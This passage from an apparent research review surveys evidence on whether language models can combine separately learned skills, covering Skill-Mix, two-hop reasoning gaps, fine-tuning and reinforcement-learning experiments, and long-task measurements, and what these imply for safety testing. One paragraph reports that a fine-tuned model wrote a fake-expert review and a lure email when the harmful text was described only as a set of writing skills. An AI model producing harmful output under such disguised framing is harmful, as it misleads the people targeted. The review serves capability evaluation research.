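Using RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they estimated that p_s is at most 0.0144, p_t at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. At these upper limits, the expected number of passages containing a given combination is about 4.7 for four skills, 0.07 for five and 0.001 for six. So at most about 7 percent of the five-skill combinations should appear in the training text, but GPT-4 earned full marks on 12 percent of them in the strict version. Even if GPT-4 copied whenever it could, about two-fifths of its successes with five skills, and nearly all of those with six, involved new combinations.

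The formula assumes that skills occur independently in text, which the researchers verified only for pairs, and rhetorical devices probably cluster in argumentative writing. If sets of five skills were just twice as common as the formula assumes, the result at k = 5 would not be evidence that the model can handle new combinations. Sets of six would have to be about 80 times as common to undermine the result at k = 6. The calculation also uses RedPajama as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. Despite these limitations, the result at k = 6 is good evidence that a model can succeed on combinations it has not seen before.

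### Steps that depend on one another

Success at combining rhetorical devices in a paragraph, as Skill-Mix requires, seems to be weak evidence about hazards that involve long causal chains. A metaphor and a syllogism can appear together without either depending on the other, and the writer can revise the whole text at the end. In a network intrusion, however, someone who misreads a program never obtains the password needed for the next step. Skill-Mix is more relevant to harms that consist of a single text, such as a fraudulent message that must be technically accurate, persuasive and in a particular person's style.

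*Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on chains of questions in which each question depends on the previous answer. Its benchmark, Skill²-Bench, covers 558 skills in nine fields. Sanjeev Arora worked on both this benchmark and Skill-Mix. Each chain has two to ten steps, and neighbouring steps come from different fields, such as a mathematical derivation followed by a scheduling problem. The paper compares each model's accuracy on a skill within a chain with its accuracy on questions that use only that skill.

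Every model lost accuracy on average in the chains, but the strongest models lost the least. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 75.0 to 70.7 percent, a relative loss of about 6 percent, and GPT-5.5 fell from 72.8 to 68.2 percent. The small open model Qwen3-4B fell from 28.4 to 15.8 percent, a relative loss of 44 percent. The most common error was to keep using the previous step's skill, for example by giving a short number when the new step required a long passage.

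The test scores each step separately, so it does not measure how often a model completes a whole chain. A loss of four points per step could lower that rate considerably. If steps succeeded independently, Opus 4.7 would complete 18 percent of six-step chains without error at 75.0 percent per step, but only 12 percent at 70.7 percent. Switching between skills would then reduce its completed chains by about a third.

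### The compositionality gap

A simpler kind of test asks factual questions that take only two steps. Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic knowledge. In a two-hop question, the answer to one question supplies the subject of the next. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model that knows both facts but gets the combined question wrong adds to the gap.

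Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the gap persists in later models. They gave each model ten worked examples and then a new question to answer immediately. On four representative tasks, the gap shrank from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39 percent in the largest (405 billion), and from 74 to 49 percent in the OLMo 2 family. The improvement slowed as the models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did as well as a 405-billion-parameter version.

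Written reasoning also narrowed the gap, but by very different amounts. The gap was 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 31 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same generation. It was 49 percent for GPT-4o and 18 percent for the reasoning model o4-mini. The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, and Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that OpenAI discloses too little about its models for anyone to identify the exact cause.

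A result about a small Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters may matter more for safety testing. Across 18 types of question, how often the model knew all the separate facts did not correlate with how often it answered the combined question. Its gap ranged from 20 to 100 percent depending on the type of question. A tester who knew only the model's scores on single facts could not have predicted which combinations it would manage.

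Khandelwal and Pavlick then looked inside the models with the logit lens, a technique that translates the activity in a middle layer into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. When models had to give the opposite of a word in Spanish, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish one. For "bogus", "authentic" came first and then "auténtico". But when they had to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any detectable sign of the director. Models evidently have two routes, one through the intermediate step and one straight to the answer, and both can produce correct answers.

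Whether a model goes straight to an answer or works through an intermediate step depends on how it represents words as long lists of numbers. The model tends to go straight to the answer when adding the same list of numbers to every input gives a result close to the right answer. This relationship explained about 65 percent of the variation between tasks. A correct answer therefore does not show that the model combined two facts in a way it could repeat with any other pair.

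*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises research showing that when a model fails, it has often retrieved the middle fact correctly, but its higher layers do not use it. This is the problem in the example of Alice's son, where the model finds Bob too late in the pass to look up Bob's wife.

Shortcuts can also make models look better at composition than they are. One of Khandelwal and Pavlick's questions is about the capital of the country that contains the Taq-i Kisra, an ancient monument in Iraq. The monument is near Baghdad, so texts about it often mention the city, and a model could answer correctly without identifying Iraq. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025) excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining two-step questions, the best models correctly combined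 facts they knew in 80 percent of cases when the intermediate answer was a country, but in only 5 percent when it was a year. Success rates can therefore vary widely with subject matter even when the number of steps is the same.

### Newer models without written reasoning

Models have since become much better at answering such questions at once. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from ages at death, atomic numbers, award winners and the order in which US states joined the union. Always guessing the most likely answer would score below 5 percent. The models had to answer immediately, with these results:

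| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Filler after the question, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300, helped the two newer models reach their scores. Filler contains no information about the answer, but it gives the model more positions in the text at which to compute. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 percent on two hops and 18 percent on three. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because Google does not let users switch off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. Greenblatt puts the chance that this greatly inflated the scores at a little under 10 percent.

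No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions, which is worse than compounding errors would predict. If a model joins one fact to the next correctly 60 percent of the time, it should answer 36 percent of questions with two joins, close to the 34 percent that Gemini 3 Pro achieved. It should still answer about 22 percent of four-hop questions, which have three joins. Models may run out of layers on four-hop questions. The limit depends on the kind of step, however. When Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 75 percent of four-hop questions, which then required only matching entries in the tables.

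Written reasoning almost eliminates the difficulty on these questions. When Opus 4.5 could reason first, it answered 96.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 99.7 percent for the single facts. Its accuracy was above 95 percent at every depth.

Models of moderate size do poorly on even the simplest two-hop questions when they answer without written reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the birth year of someone in the second group. The best models were right about half the time, compared with a third for guessing among the three years, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. When the prompt gave the birth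 year directly and had no background text, every model scored at least 99 percent.

A model's ability to combine facts also depends on how it learned them. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could combine the new facts when they wrote out their reasoning, and could do so without written reasoning if the facts had appeared together in training or in the prompt. Hazardous combinations may well join facts from otherwise unrelated documents, so answering without written reasoning would be a poor way to find them.

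In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and their co-authors estimate how quickly single-pass ability is growing. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 sets of tests and prevented them from reasoning in writing. GPT-5.5 succeeded half the time on questions that take a person about three minutes. The question length at which models succeed half the time has doubled roughly every 373 days, though the data are consistent with anything from 167 to 691 days. The questions include plain factual recall, so the trend only partly reflects composition. Earlier work on software tasks with written reasoning found a doubling time of about half a year. So the delay view seems right even for single passes, but most of the recent progress has come from models that write out their steps.

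### Separating missing facts from failed composition

The compositionality gap can count poor knowledge as a failure to combine facts. A model that gives the right date for the invention of the telephone once may have been lucky, and may then fail a longer question because it doesn't reliably know the date. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude such cases. It uses 390 questions about the dates of historical events, with tasks such as putting the discovery of penicillin, the moon landing, the invention of the telephone and the end of the First World War in order. A question counts only if the model knows each fact reliably, giving consistent correct answers when the wording changes, and answers each part of the question correctly on its own. The measure is the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong.

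The first check removed 15 to 44 percent of the cases that the second check alone would have kept. So earlier studies probably counted some failures of knowledge as failures of composition, but many failures remained after both checks.

Three models of similar size reliably recalled about 88 to 90 percent of the facts, but their failure rates differed widely on questions that combined two of them. Qwen3-8B, which was trained partly with rewards for correct final answers, failed none of these questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12 percent, and DeepHermes-3, which was trained to imitate written examples of reasoning, failed 47 percent. Every model that passed the checks failed at least two-thirds of the questions that combined six facts and at least three-quarters of those that combined eight.

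The exact figures may be unreliable. At a depth of eight, only 11 to 37 questions per model remained after the checks. The two-fact questions are unusually easy because they compare events more than fifty years apart, so part of the jump between two facts and four reflects a change in the type of question. Among four-fact questions, Qwen3-8B failed on 38.5 percent of those about which events came after a given one, but on 92.9 percent of those that required a full ranking. Of 251 failures that the researchers examined, 70 were problems of format or scoring.

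These models could write no more than four sentences of reasoning. When Qwen3-8B could reason at length, it corrected 23 of 32 failures, and its failure rate no longer rose with the number of facts (29 percent for four facts, 19 percent for six and 23 percent for eight). It got only 4 percent of ranking questions wrong, though these had been the hardest type, but it still got 53 percent wrong on questions about which events came later. So the difficulty that remained after long reasoning depended mostly on the kind of combination and little on the number of facts.

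Training also raised the limit, but only to about the number of facts in the training questions. Yu, Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions with two, four and six facts, rewarding correct answers. Its failure rate fell from 79 to 28 percent on six-fact questions, but only from 81 to 72 percent on eight-fact questions. When the training included eight-fact questions, the failure rate on them fell to 36 percent. For small models, this is consistent with the delay view if developers train on a type of combination, and with the limit view otherwise.

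### Skills that the prompt teaches

Showing a model each skill separately can make it worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) invented symbols for simple operations on words. An asterisk before two words means "give their opposites", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "reverse their order", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The query "* Rich Humble #" requires both operations, so the right answer is "Proud Poor". Each prompt mixed examples of the single operations with a few examples of the combination.

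The researchers tried nine such combinations on 12 open models. More examples of the combination improved the answers, but more examples of the single operations usually made them worse. For Llama-13B, average accuracy fell by 7.5 percent when the number of examples of each operation rose from 2 to 30. In many wrong answers, the model had applied only one of the operations, and this happened more often when the prompt contained more examples of that operation. The models seem to have matched the query to whichever examples shared its symbols, rather than treating it as a combination of two operations.

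Adding the intermediate result to the examples of the combination did not reliably help, because a model could still apply a skill at the wrong step. Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewrote the single-operation examples as incomplete versions of the combined task, with a special symbol for each missing step. The models could already do the operations, since they could give the opposite of "dry" when asked in plain English, but they needed guidance on where each skill belonged. A person who understands how the parts of a harmful project fit together could provide that guidance, so this weakness mainly hinders people who lack that understanding. The newest models in the experiment were Llama 3.3 and two systems derived from DeepSeek, and stronger models may not need the help.

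### Failures that written reasoning leaves

Some failures persist even when models reason in writing. *AgentCoMa* (2025) uses questions that each combine one step of common sense with one step of arithmetic. Models answered 51 percent of them correctly, 29 percentage points less often than they solved both steps separately. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others. Non-experts had almost no gap, so the models' gap was not simply due to confusing questions.

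Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found something similar in mathematics in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*. They divided 354 problems into intermediate steps and tested six models, allowing up to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Each model first tried every step separately, then tried the whole problem with no help, with a list of the steps, and with both the list and the answers to the steps. On 33 to 48 percent of the problems, depending on the model, it solved every step separately but never solved the whole problem, even with all the help. Excluding suspected grading errors lowered the range to 24 to 37 percent.

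Those percentages do not apply to mathematics in general, because the researchers selected problems on which one small model showed a gap. They also counted a step as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded. They withheld the final step, which turns the intermediate answers into the solution, and never tested it alone. Some failures may therefore have occurred because the model lacked the skill for the final step, not because it failed to combine skills.

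Qwen3-8B's results on one problem do look like a failure of composition. It solved both steps in all eight attempts, but when given both answers, it still failed the whole problem all eight times. With the same help, gpt-oss-20b solved the problem in six of eight attempts. Model size was a poor predictor of success in this study. With or without help, gpt-oss-20b solved 60.5 percent of the problems, while DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion parameters, solved 51.7 percent.

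A good plan made a large difference. Given the right list of steps, Qwen3-8B solved 45 percent of 38 competition problems it had previously failed, compared with 13 percent when given a list from a different problem. In a small trial with ten programming problems, 6.5 percent of attempts succeeded without help, 41.2 percent with the list of steps, and 88.8 percent with both the list and working code for the parts.

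Written reasoning and greater size therefore help most when a model fails by losing track of an intermediate result. Written reasoning made Greenblatt's recall questions nearly as easy as single facts, and newer models are getting better at those questions even without it. Stronger models also lose less performance when switching between skills, though the best models that He and colleagues tested still lost some. Neither size nor written reasoning reliably fixes a model's failure to see how the pieces of a problem fit together. This failure is the strongest support for the limit view in these tests, but a person who supplies the plan can often get around it.

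## Experiments that control what a model has been trained on

A test can show that a model handles a new combination of skills only if the testers know what the model was trained on. Developers rarely publish their training data, so Skill-Mix could only estimate how often its combinations occur in text. Researchers who choose the training data can teach a model each skill, leave out particular combinations and then test the model on those combinations.

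Researchers fully control what a model has been trained on only when they train it from scratch, usually a small model on an artificial task. Many experiments instead fine-tune an existing model, training it further on chosen examples. The model's original training data remains unknown, but researchers can reduce this problem by inventing skills that no earlier text describes.

The invented skills in these experiments have exact definitions, a program can check the answers immediately, and the question usually specifies which skills to use and in what order. Real projects seldom have all three features. The experiments can therefore show whether a kind of training helps models combine skills, but not how many hazardous combinations a large model could form.

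### Multiplication, puzzles and familiar fragments

Dziri and colleagues' 2023 experiments are still the best-known evidence for the limit view. The researchers drew each problem as a computation graph, a diagram whose points are intermediate results, with arrows connecting each result to the ones it depends on. To multiply 7 by 49, for example, one first calculates 7 × 9 = 63, writes down the 3 and carries the 6. Then 7 × 4 = 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343.

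The other two tasks were logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and a problem that programmers solve with a method called dynamic programming. In that problem, the model has to pick numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two that are next to each other in the list. From the list 3, 5, 4, the best choice is 3 and 4.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 number-picking problems and 41,000 puzzles, all below a certain size. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had practised, but its accuracy fell sharply on larger ones. Training it to write out the steps did not fix this, nor did training it on the multiplication data 60 times over, which cost $50,000.

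The fragments of computation needed for a problem had appeared in training much more often when GPT-3 got the problem right than when it got it wrong. This is the main evidence that the model matched fragments instead of learning a general procedure, though it is only a correlation. The fine-tuning data contained no four-digit by two-digit multiplications, and 82.3 percent of GPT-3's correct answers to these problems had at least one mistake in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 remembered these answers from its original training, which they did not control.

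They also proved a bound on repeated steps. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the highest chance of returning to a correct value after an error. As the number of steps grows, the bound on the success rate approaches

c/(c + ε)

Miranda's model of a reasoner that can recover from mistakes has the same form, and in it even a modest ability to recover prevents a collapse. Dziri and colleagues predict near-certain failure because they assume that c is far smaller than ε. Their reason is that a calculation that starts from a wrong number rarely reaches the right one by luck. This assumption is reasonable only for a model that never checks its work.

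Later training methods have overcome the failure on one of the three tasks. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), including Dziri, used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, initially solved 30 percent of logic puzzles like those in the 2023 study. Training on easy puzzles raised its accuracy by 61 percentage points on new easy puzzles and by 53 points on harder ones.

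The model improved much less at arithmetic. When asked to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it still scored 3 percent on the hardest of five levels after training on the four easier ones.

Sun and colleagues also tested four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Although these models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy fell from near-perfect on simple problems to almost zero on the most complex. Compounding errors were only part of the cause. In DeepSeek-R1's failed attempts at matrix problems, calculation made up about 65 percent of the reasoning at the easiest level but less than 40 percent at the hardest, where the model guessed more. Its calculations were more accurate at the harder levels. Stronger models have since replaced all four, and a tendency to guess seems easier to train away than an inability to calculate.

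### Training with written steps

GPT-3 failed despite practice with written steps, which seems to conflict with the results of Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) in *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*. They trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on facts about 2,000 invented entities and 200 relations. The model learned every fact separately, but its two-step training questions used only 95 percent of them. The two-step test questions used the other 5 percent, so the model knew both facts in each question but had never combined them.

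A model trained to give only the answer failed these questions. A model trained to name the middle entity before answering got nearly all of them right, and it tolerated some errors in the written steps it was trained on. Training with written steps also changed the computation inside the network. On familiar kinds of combination, the middle entity was detectable at a lower layer than in the other model, which left more layers for the second lookup. In the example of Alice's son, the model would find Bob early enough to look up his wife.

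Yao and colleagues tested new combinations of facts that the model already knew but kept the number of steps at two, while Dziri and colleagues tested problems with more steps than the model had practised. A model can therefore learn to form new combinations with a familiar number of steps without learning to form ones with more steps.

Writing out steps does not always help, even when the number of steps stays the same. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), models trained to write out steps got 92 percent of unfamiliar cases right on a sorting task, while models trained to answer directly got 18 percent. On another task, both kinds of models failed on unfamiliar cases, regardless of which format the researchers used for the steps.

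### Learning from examples of combined skills

In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether training models to combine a few skills helps them combine more. They split the 101 skills of Skill-Mix by category, using 53 literary and rhetorical skills, such as metaphor, for training and holding out 48 from fields such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds.

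GPT-4 wrote 13,957 short texts that each showed one, two or three skills, and the researchers fine-tuned two small open models on them. The held-out skills appeared only in single-skill texts, so the fine-tuning data contained no combination of them. The table shows how often the models earned full marks when they had to combine held-out skills.

| Model | Fine-tuning texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
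|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | None | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | One skill | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | One to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | One skill | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | One to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Better knowledge of the separate skills explains only part of the improvement. After fine-tuning on single skills, LLaMA showed a requested held-out skill 87 percent of the time, up from 46 percent, but its score on combining three such skills barely rose. That score improved only after training on examples that combined other skills. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining, which they could apply to skills they had practised only separately.

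Examples that combined more skills also helped more than additional simple ones. After training on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills each, LLaMA scored 1 percent on sets of four skills drawn from the whole list. After training on 8,000 texts, some of which had three skills, it scored 11 percent.

GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, so it might have given higher scores to models that imitated its style. The improvement remained when Claude 3 Opus graded the results instead. A more serious limitation is that the models' original training data may have contained some of the held-out combinations. The skills are also "near relatives", as Zhao and colleagues put it, since all are ways of writing a short paragraph.

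The researchers demonstrated the safety problem on a small scale by describing harmful kinds of text as sets of writing skills, without naming the harmful purpose. The fine-tuned LLaMA model wrote a product review based on invented expertise and an email meant to lure readers into clicking a link. The original model could do neither. Both examples were hand-picked and only mildly harmful, and some of the requested skills were already dubious in themselves. Still, they suggest that training a model to combine skills can make harmful combinations easier for it to produce, even though the training texts were not about harm.

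### Rewarding correct combinations

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used invented skills in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* so that they could separate learning the skills from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave each a meaningless name, such as func_16. One function deletes adjacent repeated letters, and another appends a reversed copy of the string.

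Suppose a question applies the deleting function to "tiheass" and then the copying function to the result. The first step gives "tiheas" and the second gives "tiheassaehit". In the opposite order, copying gives "tiheassssaehit" and then deleting repeats gives "tiheasaehit", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order. A third function, which replaces vowels with numbers, would turn the first answer into "t3h21ss12h3t". The question shows only the functions' names, so the model must already have learned what each one does.

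Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct first learned all 25 functions separately. The researchers then divided the functions into two groups, trained the model on combinations from one group and tested it on combinations from the other. They compared several kinds of training:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
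| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes many answers, the researchers discard the wrong ones, and the model learns to predict the rest token by token, as it did with text in its original training. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions worked much better. It also raised accuracy on combinations of four functions from 1 percent to 15 percent, though the model had never practised combining more than two.

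This training also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Before it, the model ignored part of the combination in more than half of its answers to three-function problems, and in most of the others it misunderstood how the functions fitted together. Afterwards it never ignored the combination, and 55 percent of its answers failed because it applied a single function incorrectly. Most of the remaining errors were therefore in single steps, and errors of that kind should become rarer if the delay view is right.

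On problems with five functions, the model trained with reinforcement learning led the earlier model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. If the training had only made the model more likely to give answers that it could already find occasionally, the earlier model should have caught up with more attempts, as it did on problems with one or two functions. Retrying many times would therefore not have given a user of the earlier model the same abilities.

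In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) found the same pattern in a model whose entire training data they knew. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the original model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped at first, but its gains then levelled off.

Zhao and colleagues successfully used next-token training to teach composition, so these results do not show that it can never work. Their models learned from good examples generated by GPT-4, whereas the model in Yuan and colleagues' experiment had to learn from its own occasional successes. Reinforcement learning can also make wrong answers less likely, which may explain part of its advantage.

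The ability to combine functions carried over to a different task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 95 + 18 − 14 to make 99. A model that had learned the basic skills for Countdown solved 17 percent of problems with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, with no further practice at Countdown, it solved 35 percent. With four numbers it solved only about 6 percent, but the other models solved almost none. A model with the same training on strings but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

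With this kind of transfer, a developer could make a model better at forming dangerous combinations while training it only on harmless ones. Leaving a necessary skill out of training would prevent a dangerous combination that depends on it, but developers have little reason to leave out benign skills. The direct evidence so far comes from one model with 8 billion parameters and one pair of simple tasks, so transfer between real fields could be much weaker.

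The structure of a combination, as well as its depth, affects how hard it is. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) also studied Countdown in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* and recorded the structure of each solution. Reinforcement learning helped models solve problems with more numbers and with structures they had not practised, but they learned solutions that divided the work evenly earlier than long, lopsided ones. Some lopsided structures remained difficult even when the depth was the same.

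### Practising only the parts

Reinforcement learning is much less effective when the training contains no combinations. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs of mathematical skills separately and then tested problems that needed both. For example, the model practised finding the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials:

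x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x³ − 1)(x² + 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² − 4)(x² + 1)

The answer is x² + 1, the factor both share. A person who knows both techniques still has to notice that the idea of a common divisor applies to polynomials. The training did not improve the model's score on this combination. In another case, its accuracy on one of the separate skills rose by nearly 70 points from 13 percent, but most combined tasks improved by only a few points. Pairs of closely related skills improved the most, by up to 15 points.

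This may not contradict Yuan and colleagues, whose model also failed to learn composition when it practised only single functions. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison with tasks about organising data. A single-step task might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might also ask it to delete the item at position 0, which gives [2, 4, 3], and then insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

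Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but gave little or no improvement on mixed chains, while training on chains improved both. The difference was largest on tasks that split into branches and later joined the results. On these tasks, all the models did the separate steps almost perfectly, but as the whole task grew, accuracy on it fell to nearly zero for models trained only on single steps. Training on whole tasks helped considerably, though accuracy still declined sharply with size.

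He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to compounding errors. A chain also produces intermediate situations that single-step practice may never include. They found preliminary signs of the same pattern in tests where models call software tools, a task closer to what agents do.

The training method also mattered here. When the researchers trained a model to imitate correct worked solutions, it did well on problems of the size it had practised but much worse on larger ones. Reinforcement learning extended better to larger problems.

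A result in *Select and Improve* (2026) remains hard to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' work. Although the model had the separate skills, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five mathematical problems helped only if the model had earlier seen worked examples of two-part chains. A possible reason is that a model that never completes a chain gets no reward to learn from. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve 5 percent of three-function problems before reinforcement learning, and it practised on easier two-function problems.

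### The order in which skills appear

Most of these experiments concern training that comes after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Composite skills also appear during pretraining, usually after their parts. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) followed models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of training. The models were tested on 53 simple tasks, such as changing "run" to "running", and 38 composite ones, such as changing "run" to "RUNNING".

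Models reached a fixed level of accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, even when their training data differed. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.81, where 1 means an identical order. In 54 of 76 comparisons, models reached that accuracy on the composite task no earlier than on either of its parts. In 19, they reached it on the composite task before one of the parts, and in 3, before both.

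This may somewhat encourage safety testers, because the component skills will usually appear before the combination does. But the warning time isn't fixed, and in more than a quarter of the comparisons at least one component appeared after the composite. Some composites may also never appear. Performance on those that involved reversing a word mostly stayed near zero throughout the training the researchers examined.

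Liu and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on a composite task with its activity on other tasks to predict how its accuracy on the composite task would develop. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation, depending on the model. Comparisons with simple tasks alone were still useful, but leaving out the other composite tasks raised the average error by 13.5 percentage points of accuracy.

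### Training method and model size

People who hold the delay view usually assume that models become better at composition as they grow. Arora and Goyal's theory implies that improving composition through growth alone takes a great deal of compute, while the training experiments suggest that it can be done with much less.

After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat combined three skills from the full Skill-Mix list 33 percent of the time. LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which is about five times larger but had no such training, did so 2 percent of the time in the original test. The prompts differed slightly, but the smaller model was marked more strictly, so the comparison probably does not overstate its advantage.

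*Composition-RL* (2026) provides a more direct comparison. It describes reinforcement learning on problems made by joining two existing ones, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems, which are longer than any in training.

| Model size (parameters) | Training on separate problems | Training that included pairs |
|---|---|---|
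| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

After training on pairs of problems, the smallest model did about as well as the 14-billion-parameter model did without that training. When both models had the training, the larger one still did better, but its lead shrank from 30 points to 11. The test joined problems in the same way as the training, so the benefit of this training might be smaller on tasks that combine skills differently.

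These results favour the delay view, but the length of the delay depends on what developers choose to train on as well as on how fast models grow. The limit view still has some support, because accuracy falls quickly beyond the practised depth and models failed to learn some mathematical combinations from practice on the parts. Those failures would protect against hazards only as long as nobody trained models on similar combinations. Anyone able to fine-tune an open model could do that without building a larger one, and safety tests done before the fine-tuning would then underestimate the model's ability to combine skills.

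## Measurements of long tasks

Most of the training experiments used chains of fewer than ten steps, whereas breaking into a network or running a research project can take hundreds. If models' accuracy drops sharply over long tasks, their weakness at combining skills could prevent many serious hazards even after they learn to join a few skills. Researchers measure task length either by counting the steps in an artificial task or by timing a human expert on a realistic one.

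### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task in which the model keeps a running total. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to the total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so a wrong total is a failure of execution.

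The researchers first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without having them write out their reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones that had been just as accurate on the first turn, so near-perfect accuracy on one step is a poor predictor of performance on a long chain.

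These models fell well short of the 69 or so turns that a steady 99 percent accuracy would allow, partly because their accuracy per turn declined as the task went on. The text they had to read grew longer and contained more of their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

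When the record of earlier turns had no errors, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still nearly perfect at turn 100. They did worse the more errors the record contained. Larger models coped better with long text but not with their own mistakes. A possible reason is that language models learn to predict the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with more errors. The effect also appeared in more realistic agent tests, including one about online shopping.

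Asking a model to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from its input helped. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason in writing did not have the problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Written reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and searched for the longest list each could add up with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, none of the models they tested managed more than six words. The table shows the results for leading reasoning models of 2025 and the accuracy per step each result would imply if errors were independent.

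| Model | Longest list | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5's list of numbers is 18 times as long as Gemini's, although their implied accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. This difference in length shows, in real models, the compounding that the delay view relies on. However, a model can add up a list in pieces and in any order, so the task is not a strict chain. The results also don't show whether models can choose the steps of a long task themselves.

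### Task length in human time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests agents on whole tasks in which they have to work out the steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines its main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the length of task, in human expert time, at which a model has an even chance of success according to a curve fitted to its results. The measure does not describe how long an agent can work alone, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

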